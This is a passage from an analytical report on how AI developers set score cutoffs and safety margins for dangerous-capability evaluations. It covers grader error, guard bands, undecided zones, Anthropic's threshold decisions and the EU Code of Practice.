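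|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70.0 | 70.5 | 75.0 |
| 9 | 10% | 64.9 | 64.8 | 69.3 |
| 19 | 5% | 63.4 | 63.1 | 67.6 |
| 99 | 1% | 60.7 | 60.1 | 64.6 |

If a developer has no forecast, acting at 63.4 amounts to treating a missed crossing as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Acting at the cutoff itself amounts to treating the two errors as equally bad, whether or not the developer has considered how they compare.

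A wide margin is much harder to justify for weak models. Among 10,000 models from the group averaging 50, acting at 63.4 instead of 70 cuts missed crossings from 18 to about 1, but it raises false alarms from 83 to about 600, or about 30 extra false alarms for each extra crossing caught.

For a developer's newest model, a fairly uncertain forecast near the cutoff makes little difference. A forecast of 68 moves the lines by less than a point compared with no forecast. The developer can therefore publish one fixed line in advance and compare the raw score with it, so nobody can revise the forecast after a close result. But with a confident forecast well above the cutoff, such as 76 with a standard deviation of 4, the line for a cost ratio of 1 to 9 falls to 56.8. A developer with such a forecast should turn on the safeguards without waiting for the panel.

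### Whether false alarms are cheap

The safeguards that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 offer the best case for treating false alarms as minor errors. Anthropic's announcement described filters that block a narrow class of weapons-related information. Its tests suggested that the filters would add only moderate computing costs, though they might occasionally block legitimate questions. The company could also remove the protections later if it found that the model didn't need them. The harm from a missed crossing may be irreversible, since someone could use the model to kill people before the developer discovers the mistake.

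Much of the expense is also a one-time cost. Anthropic's security measures for Opus 4 involved more than 100 controls, but a company that has built such controls for one model can extend them to the next for much less.

False alarms at other triggers are far more disruptive. One at OpenAI's Critical threshold, which applies during development, could hold up a whole research programme. Filters that are a minor nuisance to most users can make a model nearly useless to a virologist. Competition adds to the harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that when one company adopts weaker trigger conditions, the others come under pressure to match it. A developer that often raises false alarms may respond to this pressure by weakening its thresholds, which would make later missed crossings more likely.

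The harm from a missed crossing is even harder to estimate. Anterola and colleagues measure the danger of misuse by expected harm, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm from each success. A missed crossing adds only the part of that harm that the missing safeguards would have prevented.

Suppose a false alarm costs $50 million, and a missed crossing adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected cost of a miss is then $100 million, and the developer should trigger safeguards when the probability of a crossing reaches 33 percent. If a miss adds a 1 in 100 chance instead, its expected cost is $1 billion and the developer should trigger them at about 5 percent. Nobody can measure which chance is closer to the truth. For biological risks, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any numerical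 threshold based on expected harm.

Missing a real crossing is probably worse than a false alarm when the trigger only turns on narrow filters that the developer has already built, so the developer should act at a score below the cutoff. When a trigger would halt development, a developer could reasonably choose a narrower margin, but it should publish the relative weight it gave each error so that others can dispute it.

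### More graders or a wider margin

Widening the margin makes one kind of error less likely and the other more likely, while reducing panel error makes both less likely. In a manufacturing example from OIML with no guard band, measuring five times as precisely cuts the consumer's risk from 0.1 to 0.04 percent and the producer's risk from 1.5 to 0.07 percent. Whether this is worth paying for depends on the price of the better instrument.

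A larger panel is usually the better tool for a capability test. Under the earlier assumptions, going from three graders to twelve cuts the panel error from about 4 points to about 2. The margin needed to keep missed crossings at the cutoff to 5 percent then shrinks from 6.6 points to 3.3, so the developer can act at 66.7. This lowers the chance of a false alarm from 74 to 36 percent for a model with a true score of 66, and from 36 to 1 percent for a model at 62.

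With about 20 graders, the false-alarm rate at 66 returns to the original 16 percent, while missed crossings at the cutoff stay at 5 percent. Hiring nine or even seventeen more experts for a few days would probably cost much less than unnecessary safeguards on a frontier model. But experts are hard to find, and errors they share limit how much adding them helps. If the shared part of the panel error is 3 points, as in the earlier example of a common briefing, the margin can't go below 4.9 points, however many graders there are.

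Larger panels also make the panel error easier to estimate. In one of OIML's examples, a laboratory testing for a banned steroid estimates its error from only ten samples, so it multiplies that error by 1.83 instead of 1.645 to allow for the uncertainty in the estimate. If a developer estimates its panel error from the averages of three graders, the multiplier rises to 2.92. An estimated error of 4 points would then require a margin of 11.7 points, putting the acting line at 58.3. A developer limited to three graders per model should at least measure grader severity in a larger separate exercise.

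### Undecided zones

A developer can also allow a third result between yes and no. In its long-form virology tests, Anthropic treated scores between the 50 percent rule-out line and the 80 percent rule-in line as needing additional evaluation. The width of this middle zone was not based on measurement error, and noise could still push a model across either line.

A zone based on measurement error would be narrower. With a cutoff of 70 and a panel error of 4, a developer could clear models that score below 63.4, trigger at scores of 76.6 or more, and leave those in between undecided. A model with a true score of 66 would have only a 0.4 percent chance of a false trigger. But it would be undecided 74 percent of the time, and a model exactly at the cutoff 90 percent of the time.

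The developer still has to release an undecided model either with the safeguards or without them. If it applies them by default, the effective cutoff is 63.4. If it leaves them off, the cutoff is 76.6, and a model with a true score of 74 goes without safeguards 74 percent of the time. The default therefore matters more than the "undecided" label, and because Anthropic has opposite defaults for its two weapons thresholds, it would treat the same undecided score in opposite ways.

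More testing doesn't always settle the question. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, October 2026) tested 28 AI models on the rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises. A computer checks each answer against a key, so grader disagreement can't affect the scores. Before testing any model, Epstein fixed a rule with three outcomes. Models fail if the 95 percent interval around the best model's score is entirely below the pass mark, and pass if it is entirely above. If the interval includes the pass mark, the verdict is undecided and the test needs more questions.

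The best model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7 percent. The interval, from 87.1 to 96.0 percent, included the pass mark of 95, so the verdict was undecided. If the model kept scoring 92.7 percent, Epstein would need about 350 questions to conclude that it fails. To pass on the existing questions, the model would have had to answer at least 136 of the 137 correctly.

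Mistakes in the answer key could change the verdict even without graders. If two of the model's 127 correct answers turned out to be wrong, the interval would end at 94.9 and the verdict would become a fail. Epstein had already found one mistake in the key, about how long to treat a teenager after rheumatic fever. Before he corrected it, one more such mistake would have been enough to change the verdict.

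Epstein also raised the pass mark from 90 to 95 after seeing some of the results. This didn't affect the latest verdict, since the interval includes both marks, but it shows why a developer should set its cutoff, as well as its rule, before seeing results. He points out that the rule is also weak because it sets no maximum number of questions. Each time he adds questions and checks again, the interval could fall entirely on one side of the cutoff by chance.

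A developer would have similar trouble settling a panel score close to the cutoff. If three graders give a model 68, the 95 percent interval runs from about 60 to 76. Even if the average stayed at 68, the panel would need about 45 graders to bring the whole interval below 70. A developer will rarely be able to hire that many, so it needs a default for undecided models.

### A score of 0.604 against a cutoff of 0.6

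In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on an automated test made up of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic calculated the score as a weighted average of the task scores. A score below 0.6 would have ruled out AI R&D-4, and a higher score called for closer scrutiny.

The rule called for closer scrutiny, so Anthropic looked at other evidence and decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. None of the 18 heavy users it surveyed among its staff thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. Anthropic also expected the model to struggle to stay coherent over several weeks of work.

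Anthropic also counted it in the model's favour that it had "just barely reached" the cutoffs on its automated tests. A score of 0.604 is weaker evidence of a dangerous capability than 0.9, but 0.596 would have been almost equally weak evidence of safety, even though it would have met the formal test for ruling the capability out. A developer that discounts scores just above a cutoff should therefore discount scores just below it by the same amount.

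A false alarm would have required fairly little extra work here. Opus 4.5, like Opus 4.6 after it, already had the required security, so a trigger would mainly have added the written case about risks from the model's own goals. Anthropic hadn't prepared a full one for Opus 4.5, but it promised sabotage risk reports for later models and explained that this would let it comply with its policy without making difficult calls about edge cases. When a trigger mostly requires a document, it makes sense to write the document every time, whether the score is 0.596 or 0.604.

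### Acting without a verdict

Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model needed them, partly to gain experience with the protections before they became necessary. Its policy at the time called for stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it.

That clause was a safety margin stated in words. Like a guard band below the cutoff, it put the burden on the developer to show that a model was clearly safe. But without a number, outsiders couldn't check how far below the cutoff a model had to score. Anthropic could have published the margin in units of panel error, at least for the tests that experts graded.

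In 2026, Anthropic moved further away from yes-or-no cutoffs. The policy version it adopted in February still requires it to address whether a model has crossed each threshold. But in its account of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would focus less on ruling capabilities in or out and more on the overall level of risk. If its safeguards already keep the risk low, it may say less about whether the model has crossed the threshold. For Mythos Preview, it wrote that it was hard to be confident about CB-1 and applied strong protections anyway.

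This makes grader noise nearly harmless at CB-1, because the safeguards stay on whichever way a close score falls. It helps much less at CB-2, where Anthropic still relied on a finding that the model had not crossed the threshold. The wording of that threshold was also unclear, which a margin based on panel error can't account for. Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to the people it was worried about, just by making them more productive. It said this wasn't what it had meant and that it would probably revise the text.

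An overall judgment of risk also has to end in a decision on whether to release the model, and the same errors can affect it. Outsiders will find it harder to see how close the decision was. Anthropic could keep the broader assessment and still publish, for the tests that mattered most, the scores at which it acts and how much error its grading panels make.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security commitments for developers of the most advanced models and explicitly calls for a safety margin. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to its drafters' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, so its requirements bind only the developers that sign it.

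According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a developer that follows the code must quantify a safety margin when it assesses a model before release. The margin must account for gaps and limitations in the developer's evaluations and for the chance that someone gets around its safeguards. Disagreement among graders is a limitation of an evaluation, so a developer could include a figure such as the 6.6 points above in its margin.

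The margin applies to the decision about whether a risk is acceptable, which is broader than comparing one score with one cutoff. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must define measurable risk tiers in advance, which prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. But developers also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, so a developer could adopt a generous margin and cancel it out by choosing a lenient tier at the start.
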